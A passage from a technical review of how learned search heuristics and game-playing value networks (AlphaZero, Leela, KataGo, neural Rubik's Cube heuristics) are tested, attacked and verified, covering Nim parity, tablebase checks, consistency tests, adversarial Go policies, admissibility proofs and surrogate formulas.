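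Kong and colleagues also checked the value head's training targets against the solver. In the ordinary agent's Connect Four games, the solver classed 814 positions as lost for the player to move, but that player won from 117 of them (14%) because the opponent made a mistake. In such a position, the value head's target is +1, while the exact value is −1. The share was no lower for the second agent, which was trained with the solver (17%). This is not surprising, because the extra loss term corrects only the policy head, and the value head still learns from game results.

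### Nim, where the values can be no better than guesses

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple rule gives the exact value of any position: the player to move is in a losing position exactly when the nim-sum is zero. The nim-sum is the total of the heap sizes when they are added in binary without carrying.

For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, one and five 1s. An odd count gives 1 and an even count gives 0, so the nim-sum is 1011, and the player to move can win. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, which leaves an even count in every column.

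Each column depends on whether a count is odd or even, so an approximate count is no better than a guess. This makes Nim hard for a network that learns by gradual improvement. If part of a chess position is hidden, the rest usually still gives some indication of who is better. Zhou and Riis (2022) point out in *Impartial Games* that in Nim the visible part may give no indication of the outcome.

AlphaZero-style agents trained on Nim, starting from five, six or seven heaps with 1, 3, 5 and so on objects in them. After 500 rounds of training, the sign of the value head's output was right in about 90% of positions with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and near 50% with seven, which is no better than chance. Yet the training loss fell in all three cases, and even the seven-heap agent gained rating points against its own earlier versions before levelling off. Neither the loss nor the rating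 showed that the network had failed to learn the rule that determines which positions are winning.

Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best result from the normal starting position and an *expert* if it finds the best move in every position. In Nim, a player can be a champion without being an expert. If the game starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, the first player only has to know how many counters to take from the heap of two. Every remaining heap then holds one counter, so later moves cannot affect the result. An agent can therefore become a champion by memorising one move, but it would need to compute parity to play the same opening correctly with any number of single-counter heaps.

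Some of the errors were too large for search to correct. In the position worked out above, the policy head gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the last heap, which loses, and at most 0.2% to the winning move. The search did not find the winning move in more than four million simulations, even though the value head correctly rated the position after the losing move as terrible for the player who made it. The visit shares that Zhou and Riis report imply that the search tried the winning move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in all. In a six-heap position where the policy head was less certain, the search did settle on the right move, which received over half of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99% after four million.

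At the start of the seven-heap game, neither head gave any guidance. The policy was nearly uniform over the 49 moves and the values were close to zero. After four million simulations, two of the three winning moves had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than an even split would give them. (For the third, Zhou and Riis list taking seven counters from the heap of nine. By the nim-sum rule, the winning move there is to take three.)

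Two further experiments were meant to show whether the problem lay in the networks or in the self-play training. The first replaced the network with lookup tables in the five-heap game. The tables chose the right move about twice as often as the policy head had, but their values were no more accurate than the value head's. This experiment did not cover seven heaps, where the network's values had become inaccurate. In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from particular heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which doesn't involve parity, and the network learned it within ten rounds. Zhou and Riis conclude that parity is the main obstacle. The second experiment supports this, although the changed game is also much simpler in every other respect. They say they have not shown that AlphaZero cannot master Nim.

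They found related weaknesses in chess. In an endgame composed to imitate a small game of Nim, Leela's policy head gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move. The value head correctly favored White after the winning move, giving it a 90.3% chance, and the search corrected the choice within a few nodes. In another position, from a game against Stockfish, Leela had not found a forced mate in five after searching a million nodes.

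### Chess endgames

Chess programmers have computed the result of every position with up to seven pieces and stored the results in databases called endgame tablebases. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero on all the non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

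The six four-piece endgames contain about 20.6 million test positions. Choosing moves from the policy head alone, a strong Leela network made 47,581 mistakes, or 0.23%. With 400 simulations per move, it made 714. In the three-piece endgames, it made only five mistakes with the policy head alone, and the same search removed them all.

The remaining mistakes were unevenly spread. In queen-against-rook endgames, the policy head made mistakes in 2% of drawn positions, which were only 3.4% of the total, and in 0.15% of won positions. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate and found more errors at the lengths with few positions. This is consistent with the finding that AlphaZero performs worst on the kinds of positions it has trained on least, although they did not count how often each type of position had occurred in training.

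Their case studies show how the two heads interact. In one position, the policy head gave a slightly higher probability to a queen move that only draws (0.107) than to the winning move (0.097). The value head rated the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the position after the queen move at 0.01, so the search switched to the winning move after a few simulations. In another position, the policy head gave a slightly higher probability to the right pawn move, but the value head rated a drawing king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105. The search switched to the king move and still chose it after 1,600 simulations. It returned to the pawn move at about 2,700, when it had looked far enough ahead to confirm the win. More search eventually helped in all the cases they examined, but a short search can make a network's play worse.

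Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, extended the comparison to Stockfish and to a 1% sample of some five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. To match the engines evenly, they set both to a rating of 2,850, well below full strength, so the figures are more useful for comparing endgames than for judging the networks. For example, Stockfish made mistakes in almost 10% of the drawn positions with queen against rook and in none of those with rook against bare king.

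These studies graded moves, and a network can choose the right move even when its value estimate is wrong, as the tic-tac-toe agents did. The tablebase results therefore do not directly bound the errors of Leela's value head. Haque and colleagues left measuring those errors to later work.

### Metamorphic tests

When exact values are unavailable, one can still compare a heuristic's outputs with each other. A metamorphic test uses two or more inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers. For example, swapping the colours in a chess position should not change the prospects of the player to move.

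Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the idea in general terms. If inputs x₁, x₂, … satisfy a condition P, then their true values must satisfy a condition Q. The test looks for inputs that satisfy P while the model's outputs violate Q. They applied four such checks to Leela:

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. (Leela scores a position for the side to move, so the sign should flip.)
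- **Board transformations.** With no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
- **Position mirroring.** Exchanging the two sides' positions, including their castling rights and whose turn it is, should also change nothing.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that the engine considers best should leave the evaluation roughly the same.

The board-transformation checks used 200,000 randomly generated positions with eight pieces. The other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela searched 400 nodes per position, which is enough for superhuman play, and gave an expected result between −1 and +1.

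| Check | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | by more than 0.25 | by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but in one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black played it, the estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed checkmate.

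The rows of the table are not directly comparable. The first row reports the largest difference over seven transformations, and its positions are of a kind that almost never arises in games. The result in the last row is probably due largely to Leela's input format, which always presents the board from the side of the player to move. The network therefore receives almost the same input for a position and its mirror image, and would evaluate them similarly even if it had learned nothing about chess.

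For recommended moves, Fluri and colleagues also varied the amount of search. A single node means no search at all, only the network.

| Nodes searched | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | by more than 0.25 | by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | less than 0.01% |

With 400 nodes of search, differences above 0.5 were about a hundred times rarer than without search. The masking effect also appears here, in a game whose exact values are unknown.

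Not all of the 53.9% are training errors. Sandmann and colleagues explain that, because the value head is trained on self-play results, the value of a position should equal the average of the values after each move, weighted by how likely the move is. The value after the best move is somewhat higher than this average, so even a network that reproduced its training target perfectly would show small differences on this check. It would show none when the move is forced, because the average is then just the value after that move.

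The same effect appears in Stockfish, and it doesn't depend on a neural network. Fluri and colleagues tested version 15.1, which could use either its network or the older hand-written formula, and gave each enough search to match Leela's strength. This took 81,000 nodes with the network and 4.1 million with the formula. Under board transformations, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 1.8% of positions with the network and 0.4% with the formula. When the formula had only 81,000 nodes too, its figure rose to 6.9%. Most of its apparent consistency had come from the search. (Stockfish's scores reach the ends of the scale more easily than Leela's, so the two engines' rates aren't comparable.)

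*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier dispute about Stockfish that has a similar explanation. Méndez and colleagues tested the engine on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations from every symmetry they tried. Martin and colleagues reproduced this result at the original search depth of ten half-moves, but the engine was much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. For each position, the deviations disappeared beyond a certain depth.

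### Why a failure proves more than a pass

Suppose two positions must have the same true value, but the heuristic outputs 0.6 for one and 0.1 for the other. Whatever the true value is, at least one output is wrong by 0.25 or more, half the difference between them. This proves an error without anyone having to solve either position, though it doesn't show which output is off by that much.

Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. A heuristic that returns 0 for every position passes all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks but contains no knowledge of chess. A network can also pass the mirror-image check by making the same mistake in a position and its mirror image. Evaluating both positions and returning the average guarantees a pass on that check, however poor the network is. Tests also cover few positions. If 300,000 random positions produce no failure, the true failure rate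 could still be as high as one in 100,000, and higher among positions unlike those in the sample.

Metamorphic tests are still useful for checking a specific idea about what a network has learned. If someone believes that a network has learned a rule for pawnless endings that treats all directions on the board alike, a single large change in its evaluation when the board is rotated refutes that belief.

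### When two positions are not equivalent

A failed test proves an error only if the true values are related as the test assumes. In standard chess, castling can make that assumption false for left–right reflection. The reflection moves a king from e1 to d1, where the rules do not allow castling, so if White can still castle in the original position, White has a move there that the reflected position lacks. If the king needs that move to reach safety, the original may be fine and the reflection lost, and a perfect evaluator would give them different values.

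Hu and colleagues met this problem when they tested six language models from late 2025 as chess evaluators. In 349 of the 500 pairs in their mirror test, and 223 of the 500 in their rotation test, the original position had castling rights that the transformed position could not keep. To limit the effect, they kept a pair only if a short Stockfish search scored its two positions within 80 centipawns of each other (a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn). The pairs with castling rights are therefore equivalent only to within that tolerance, and only so far as a short search can be trusted, so a difference of 50 centipawns between a model's two answers doesn't show that the model is inconsistent.

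Hu and colleagues counted a pair as consistent if the answers differed by at most 300 centipawns, a wide margin. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both positions in 486 of the mirror pairs, and in 120 of these the scores differed by more than 300. Castling is unlikely to explain differences that large. Fluri and colleagues avoided the effect of castling by rotating and reflecting only positions without castling rights.

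The rotation results were far worse. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the 500 rotated pairs. The mean errors can mislead here. GPT-5.1 had the highest, mainly because it gave ordinary scores to 366 of the pairs. DeepSeek Chat had a much lower mean, but it covered only 32 pairs, because in most of the others the model announced a forced mate or gave no evaluation. When the models declined to evaluate a rotated position, they nearly always called it illegal, often claiming that one side had two kings. All the positions were legal. The models had misread the text that encodes the board, so these failures are evidence more of how they read a position than of how they judge one.

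### Searching for failures

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare errors. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random positions, then repeatedly keeps those whose evaluation changes most under a 180° rotation, swaps pieces between them and makes small random changes. With 1,600 nodes of search, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, and the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2% to 0.5%, depending on the run. The genetic algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling did, as expected from a method that selects for large ones.

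In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to search for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program of the AlphaZero type. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well. It won by steering games into positions where KataGo makes serious blunders. In the best-known version, the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of connected stones and fails to react while the adversary surrounds and captures the ring.

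The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help, so it does not depend on some invisible detail of KataGo's weights. KataGo was searching in these games, but the search did not correct the errors in time, which shows that masking has limits. By Zhou and Riis's definitions, KataGo was not even a champion, since a champion has to hold its own against every opponent from the normal starting position.

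KataGo's developers added the losing positions to its training data, but Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-constructed examples of the attack, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender train against each other, and a different type of network. Some of the defended programs withstood the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again cyclic. The extra training had taught the programs to handle particular examples of the pattern, but not to evaluate encircled groups correctly in general.

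## Whether a property can be guaranteed for every state

Tests and attacks reach only some of the states that a heuristic may have to evaluate, but a guarantee has to cover all of them. Admissibility is a good property to examine because it has an exact definition and A* needs it to guarantee an optimal solution.

### What a million clean samples establish

Suppose someone draws 1,000,000 random states of Rubik's Cube, computes the length of the shortest solution for each, and finds that a learned heuristic overestimates none of them. If the heuristic overestimates a share p of all states, the chance of finding no overestimates in the sample is (1 − p)^1,000,000, or about e^(−1,000,000p). It falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million, so the true rate is at most about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. But the cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, so the heuristic could still overestimate about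 1.3 × 10¹⁴ of them.

Doubling the number of samples only halves this bound. Getting it below one state in the whole cube would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ samples, three times the number of states, so checking every state once would be less work. The bound also holds only for states drawn in the same way as the sample, and a search does not visit states at random.

How much harm the remaining overestimates do depends on where they are and how large they are. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, proved that if h is 0 at the goal and A* may reopen closed states, the solution it returns costs at most

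max over v of [h(v) − h*(v)]

more than the best one, where v ranges over the states of a lowest-cost path. The proof resembles the one for admissible heuristics. When A* selects the goal at cost C, some open state v on the lowest-cost path has the smallest possible g(v). A* preferred the goal to v, so C ≤ g(v) + h(v), whereas the best solution costs g(v) + h*(v). Subtracting one from the other gives the bound. In the small example with states A and B, h(A) was 2 too high, and the path that A* returned cost 1 too much.

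Some overestimates are therefore harmless. If every move costs 1, solution costs are whole numbers, so A* still finds an optimal solution with a heuristic that never overestimates by 1 or more.

### Training a network to avoid overestimates

Squared error penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally. Futuhi and Sturtevant designed a loss, Cross-Entropy Admissibility, that penalizes them differently, and used it to train networks that replace pattern databases for Rubik's Cube. A pattern database ignores part of a puzzle and stores the minimum number of moves needed to solve the rest. The 8-corner database, for example, ignores the edge pieces and stores this number for each of the 88,179,840 arrangements of the corners. Solving the whole cube also solves the corners, so an entry never exceeds h*.

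The network outputs a probability p_k for each possible entry k. If the true entry is t, the loss for one state is

−log [ Σ (k/t)^β p_k ] − η log p_t,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to t. Probability on t counts in full, probability below t counts at a discount that β controls, and probability above t does not count at all. The second term, with a small weight η, pulls the network towards the exact entry.

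Suppose t = 8 and the network gives 8 a probability of 0.4 and a neighbouring value the remaining 0.6. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.92 whether the neighbour is 7 or 9. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the new loss is 1.01 if the neighbour is 9 and 0.17 if it is 7.

The table compares the two losses, with the reported rates converted into approximate numbers of entries. It also includes compressed databases that use about as much memory as the networks. A compressed database merges groups of entries and keeps the lowest value in each group, so it never overestimates.

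| Database | Entries | Overestimated entries, ordinary loss | Overestimated entries, new loss | Average value, new loss | Average value, compressed database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 88 million | 176,000 | 26 | 8.76 | 6.84 |
| 7 edges | 511 million | 7.2 million | 10,000 | 7.45 | 6.83 |
| 6 edges | 43 million | 3.8 million | 3,800 | 6.92 | 6.68 |

The networks trained with the new loss give higher values than the compressed databases and so guide a search better. A search with the 8-corner network generated fewer than half as many states. But unlike the compressed databases, the networks are not admissible.

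The 8-corner network overestimates the cost of some states, although Futuhi and Sturtevant describe it as fully admissible. Their reported rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to about 26 overestimated entries, and each causes at least one real overestimate. For each of these entries, playing the shortest solution for the corners in reverse from the solved cube produces a complete cube with the same corner arrangement, and this cube's exact cost equals the entry. A network value above the entry is therefore above h* in that state. Most other states with the same corners need many more moves, so the network probably does not overestimate there.

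The database also makes a full guarantee possible. A computer can run the network on all 88 million entries, and if none of the outputs is too high, the network is admissible on all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states of the cube. A program could also store the 26 exceptions in a list and consult it before running the network. This approach requires the complete database but no understanding of the weights. The check must use the same arithmetic as the search, because rounding can push a value over the limit. Futuhi and Sturtevant, for example, train their networks with 32-bit numbers and run them with 16-bit ones.

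### How many training problems are enough

Another way to use samples is to ask how many solved problems a learner needs before its average performance on them predicts its average performance on new ones. Sakaue and Oki (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search*, gave the first such bounds, for heuristics with a freely adjustable value for each of n states. Greedy search uses only the order in which the heuristic ranks the states, so it can behave in at most n! ways. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the number of problems needed therefore grows at most roughly as n log n. For A\*, their general bound is about n² log n, or about n log n if the costs are whole numbers of moderate size.

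They also proved that the pseudo-dimension, the measure of complexity behind these bounds, grows at least in proportion to n. With n = 4.3 × 10¹⁹, this approach requires far more problems than anyone could solve. Futuhi and Sturtevant improved on it by largely replacing n with the number of database entries for a heuristic trained on a pattern database. For a neural network, they derived a bound that depends mainly on the numbers of layers and weights.

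These bounds are more realistic, but they still concern averages. A network whose average excess cost is close to zero can still overestimate in a trillion states. In an experiment with the 8-corner database, the gap between the average on the training sample and the true average shrank roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many samples, and no sample of this kind reduces it to zero.

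### Subtracting a safety margin

If some overestimates survive training, one could lower every prediction by the same amount. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, first trains a network with slightly lowered targets and a loss that weights overestimates 100 times as heavily as underestimates. The method then subtracts an offset δ:

h_cal(s) = max(h₀(s), h(s) − δ),

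where h₀ is a simple heuristic already known to be admissible, such as 0. If δ is at least as large as the network's worst overestimate in any state, h_cal is admissible. This is easy to prove, but finding the worst overestimate over all states is as hard as the original problem.

Sahay estimates δ from 10,000 scrambled puzzles. It is the largest amount by which h(s) exceeds d, the number of random moves in the scramble, or 0 if h(s) never exceeds d. Undoing the scramble solves the puzzle, so h*(s) ≤ d, and any estimate above d is an overestimate. But an estimate below d can be one too. Suppose ten random moves lead to a state six moves from the goal, and the network outputs 9. The network overestimates by 3, but the method records no overestimate because 9 is less than 10. δ can therefore be too small, so the resulting offset is not conservative, although Sahay describes it that way.

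The calibrated heuristics showed no overestimates in Sahay's tests on three small puzzles. But for the 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, the test also used scramble depth in place of the exact cost, so it could miss the same errors. On that cube and on a 3 × 3 version of Lights Out, the search expanded the same number of states on average with and without the offset δ. This suggests that δ was 0 and that training had already removed the overestimates the tests could detect.

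The best evidence comes from a check of all 512 states of the small Lights Out puzzle. A network trained with ordinary squared error overestimated in 13.5% of them, and the network trained with the asymmetric loss overestimated in none. Because the check covered every state, it guarantees that the second network never overestimates on that puzzle. The squared-error network had shown no overestimates on the ten thousand test scrambles, which is odd because that many scrambles should reach nearly all 512 states. The two figures may come from different trained networks.

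Subtracting δ also cannot make an inconsistent heuristic consistent. If h(s) = 7 and h(s′) = 4 on a step that costs 1, the estimate drops by 3, but consistency allows a drop of at most 1. After subtracting 2, the values are 5 and 2, and the drop is still 3. The drop can change only where h₀ replaces the network's estimate, and an offset large enough to do that everywhere would leave the network unused. Dividing h reduces the drops. If no step of cost 1 lowers h by more than 3, then h/3 is consistent, but it guides the search much less well.

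Sahay reports that A* did not have to reopen any states in these experiments, so inconsistency caused no visible problems. Inconsistency would matter more to anyone who wanted to prove admissibility, because consistency makes that proof possible without knowing h*.

### Proving admissibility one step at a time

Take any state s₀ from which a goal can be reached, and let s₀, s₁, …, s_k be a lowest-cost path to a goal. If h is consistent, then on each step

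h(s_i) − h(s_{i+1}) ≤ c(s_i, s_{i+1}).

When one adds these inequalities, every value of h on the left cancels except the first and the last:

h(s₀) − h(s_k) ≤ c(s₀, s₁) + … + c(s_{k−1}, s_k) = h*(s₀).

If h is 0 at the goals, then h(s_k) = 0, so h(s₀) ≤ h*(s₀). A state with no path to a goal needs no check, because its remaining cost is infinite.

For this proof, a verifier would only have to show that h is 0 at every goal and that no step lowers h by more than the cost of that step. Neither condition involves h*, so the verifier would not have to solve any puzzles. If it found a step that breaks the second condition, this proof would fail, but the heuristic might still be admissible.

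A heuristic that narrowly violates these inequalities can still be useful. If every move costs 1 and no step lowers h by more than 1 + ε, the same addition gives h(s) ≤ (1 + ε)h*(s), so dividing h by 1 + ε makes it admissible. But this limit must hold on every step. The network that Numeroso and colleagues trained satisfied 99.5% of the inequalities, but that percentage alone doesn't limit how much it violated the others.

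### Machine-checked proofs for heuristics written as programs

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for heuristics that a language model writes as ordinary programs. For each planning domain, a coding agent writes a heuristic and a proof that the heuristic is 0 at the goals and consistent on every step from a reachable state. It writes both in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A small trusted part of Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent.

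Their heuristic for Miconic, a domain in which a lift carries passengers, shows how such a proof works. It adds

2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers aboard) + (floors the lift must still visit).

It leaves out the current floor and passengers already delivered. Each waiting passenger still has to board and leave, and each passenger aboard has to leave. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger is waiting on floor 2 to go to floor 5, and another is aboard and also going to floor 5. The estimate is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. This is the exact cost, because the lift has to go to floor 2, let the passenger board, go to floor 5, and let each passenger leave.

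We can prove consistency by checking each type of action. Moving the lift reaches at most one required floor, so it lowers the estimate by at most 1. Boarding changes one passenger's contribution from 2 to 1, and leaving changes it from 1 to 0. Both happen on the current floor, so neither reduces the number of floors still to visit. So no action lowers the estimate by more than its cost of 1.

The agent produced a heuristic and a valid proof for each of the 13 domains that Pereira and colleagues tried, taking 70 minutes on average and costing about $17 per domain. With these heuristics, their planner solved 348 of 1,170 test problems, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 272. More than half of this lead came from one domain, Spanner, where the heuristic detects states with too few tools left to finish the job.

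Each proof covers problems of any size that satisfy its stated assumptions, such as every block having at most one other block directly on top of it. The planner checks these assumptions first, and it rejected three test problems that did not meet them. The guarantee also relies on some software that has not been proved correct, including the Lean compiler and the program that reads the problem description.

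### What network verifiers can handle

The Miconic proof is short because each term of the heuristic counts remaining actions. A neural network has no such terms, so a proof would have to derive the same inequalities from its weights. Existing tools for proving properties of trained networks take a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, then search for a proof that the condition holds for every input in the set or for a counterexample.

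To check consistency with such a tool, one could join two copies of the network, feed s to one and s′, the state after a given move, to the other, and test whether h(s) − h(s′) can exceed the cost of the move. On Rubik's Cube, a move only rearranges the input numbers, so twelve checks, one for each quarter-turn, would cover every move from every state. There seems to be no published proof of this kind for a neural heuristic on a puzzle of this size.

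Guaranteeing a property for every state is hard partly because of scale. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that exact verification is NP-hard even for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each unit is either active or inactive, and in the worst case the solver has to consider exponentially many combinations. Faster tools compute bounds on the output over the whole set of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to prove or disprove the property, the tools split the set and compute bounds for each part.

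Loose bounds would be a particular problem for consistency. If a tool shows only that each copy's output lies between 0 and 20, the two outputs could differ by as much as 20, but the proof needs a difference of at most 1. The tool therefore has to track how the two outputs vary together. It also has to exclude inputs that don't describe a real state of the puzzle, or it may return a counterexample that can never occur.

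The survey's benchmarks use small, fully connected networks that control tasks such as balancing a pole or avoiding aircraft collisions. For one collision-avoidance network, finding the exact set of inputs that lead to unsafe actions took 6,352 seconds. A sampling-based method found about 90% of that set in 0.3 seconds, but without a strict guarantee. Transformers, which Leela now uses, are harder still to verify, because their attention and softmax operations do not split into straight-line pieces as ReLU units do.

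The closest successes with neural networks come from control theory. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that decreases as a system moves towards a stable state, so a condition on each small step can guarantee the system's long-term behaviour. Marzari and colleagues describe recent work that trains neural networks as Lyapunov functions and verifies them, but they note that it needs a model of the system and has the same limits of scale. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a related idea to bound the error of a learned value function. Its proofs allow a small error at every moment and add up these errors over time, much as ε accumulated along a path above.

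In planning, the proofs concern neural policies, which choose actions, rather than the accuracy of value estimates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method by Vinzent and colleagues that groups states according to conditions such as "the truck is full". It then finds every group the policy could reach, and possibly some it could not. If none of these groups contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe. The method did better than listing the states one by one, but it needs full access to the network, a formal model of the problem and conditions that a person supplies. Many of its speed-ups work only for ReLU networks.

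A planner doesn't need a verified network if the surrounding calculation guarantees admissibility, as in *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning*. That paper's network learns to imitate the best divisions of action costs, which an exact but slower method computes for the training problems.

### What complexity theory rules out

Admissibility alone does not make a heuristic useful, and accuracy is harder to achieve. In *The (Un)Scalability of Informed Heuristic Function Estimation in NP-Hard Search Problems*, Pendurkar, Huang and colleagues (2023) considered families of problems that can grow without limit, such as sorting a stack of n pancakes with the fewest flips. Finding the best solution to such problems is NP-hard, so no known method does it in time polynomial in n.

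1. Suppose that all costs are whole numbers and that a network's error is below ½ in every state. Rounding its output then gives h* exactly.
2. With h* and a suitable rule for ties, A* goes straight to the goal, which takes only polynomial time when the solution is not too long.
3. If the size of the network also grew only polynomially with n, the network and the search together would amount to a polynomial-size circuit for each n, and these circuits would solve an NP-complete problem.
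4. Every problem in NP would then have such circuits. In the usual notation, NP ⊆ P/poly.

Most researchers believe that NP is not contained in P/poly, because containment would have surprising consequences elsewhere in complexity theory. If they are right, a network whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in n must be wrong by at least ½ in some states as the problems get larger.

Learning to rank states does not avoid this limit. If a small network could rank states so well that search always went straight to an optimal solution, it would solve the same NP-complete problem.

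However, the theorem does not apply to the ordinary Rubik's Cube, whose size is fixed. One bad state is enough to satisfy the theorem, so a network could still be accurate on nearly all the states that a search visits. It also concerns only optimal solutions. Finding a shortest solution to a sliding-tile puzzle of arbitrary size is NP-hard, but simple methods quickly find a solution that may be longer.

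In general, a slightly larger error would not do almost as well. Pendurkar and colleagues cite Helmert and Röger's result that A* may have to explore exponentially many states even when the heuristic is never wrong by more than a small constant.

Pendurkar and colleagues also looked for the smallest network that could fit 3,000 solved states at each problem size. In Blocksworld, the required number of weights kept rising steeply. In pancake sorting and the travelling salesman problem, the number rose until n = 7 and then fell, while the error on new states kept growing. The networks had begun to memorise the sample. The researchers say these experiments do not confirm the theorem, because they show only what standard training could fit to a fixed sample.

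Pendurkar and colleagues conclude that fitting networks to h* is inherently unscalable and that researchers should look for other ways to combine learning with search. This is reasonable if the aim is to find optimal solutions to ever larger problems, but an inaccurate network can still be very useful for a puzzle of fixed size. They note that DeepCubeA's estimates tended to be too low, but that it still solved Rubik's Cube while expanding fewer states than a search with specialised pattern databases.

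## Explaining the output with simpler formulas

A surrogate is a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate a network's output. It can help show what a heuristic's values depend on, whereas a proof of admissibility only limits those values. For example, someone could run AlphaZero's value head on many positions, measure concepts such as material balance and mobility in each, and find the weighted sum that best matches the network's values. This needs only inputs and outputs, so it works for any evaluation function, but how informative the weights are depends on the positions and concepts used in the fit.

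### A formula for AlphaZero's value head

McGrath and colleagues fitted the formula

v̂(s) = tanh(w₁c₁(s) + w₂c₂(s) + … + b)

to the value head's output v(s). Each c is a concept, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, and AlphaZero's value head ends with the same function. The researchers chose the weights that minimised the average of |v̂ − v| over 100,000 positions and set aside another 30,000 for testing. They repeated the fit for networks saved at different points in training, so they could follow each weight over a million training steps. They used the absolute error because squared error systematically made the piece weights too small.

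The simplest version used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If a pawn has a weight of 0.15 and a queen a weight of 1.4 (invented numbers), then in an otherwise level position an extra pawn gives v̂ = 0.15 and an extra queen gives 0.89. An extra queen and pawn give 0.91, so the pawn adds little once the game is nearly won. With these weights, a queen is worth 1.4/0.15 = 9.3 pawns. In the real fits, the ratios settled near the usual textbook values (3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen) after about 128,000 training steps.

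The piece values that other papers quote for AlphaZero come from a different fit. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of formula to predict the results of self-play games, and obtained 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. This fit describes how AlphaZero's games tend to end, which could differ from what a fit to v, the network's estimate, describes wherever the network is wrong. The values also depend on the rules. In a variant where pawns can move sideways, a queen was worth only 5.92 pawns, presumably because the pawns had become more valuable. Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as a gold standard.

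McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with six terms from Stockfish 8: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each term by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material and space were the first to have weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but became much more important only from about 32,000. The weight of imbalance stayed close to zero. According to ChessBase's account of the work, which includes comments from the researchers, material later lost some of its weight as king safety gained.

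The early part of this order is less certain than the later part. In the first version of the paper, material comes into use at 16,000 steps and space emerges late. In both versions of the paper, material comes before mobility and king safety. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, found the same when he compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero, before seeing the other results. He judged that the network handled material only crudely at 16,000 steps and solidly at 32,000, and that the main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety.

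Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written formula in 2023, but researchers such as Sandmann and colleagues still take their list of concepts from version 8. A surrogate built on this list cannot give any weight to a concept that the programmers of that version did not write down.

### Why the weights can mislead

Suppose mobility equals half the material balance in every position in a sample. If we leave out the tanh, a surrogate with weights of 1 for material and 0 for mobility gives the same values on this sample as one with weights of 0.5 and 1, or 0 and 2. Their values differ once mobility changes while material stays the same.

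| Weights (material, mobility) | Material 4, mobility 2 | Material 4, mobility −1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (0.5, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | −2 |

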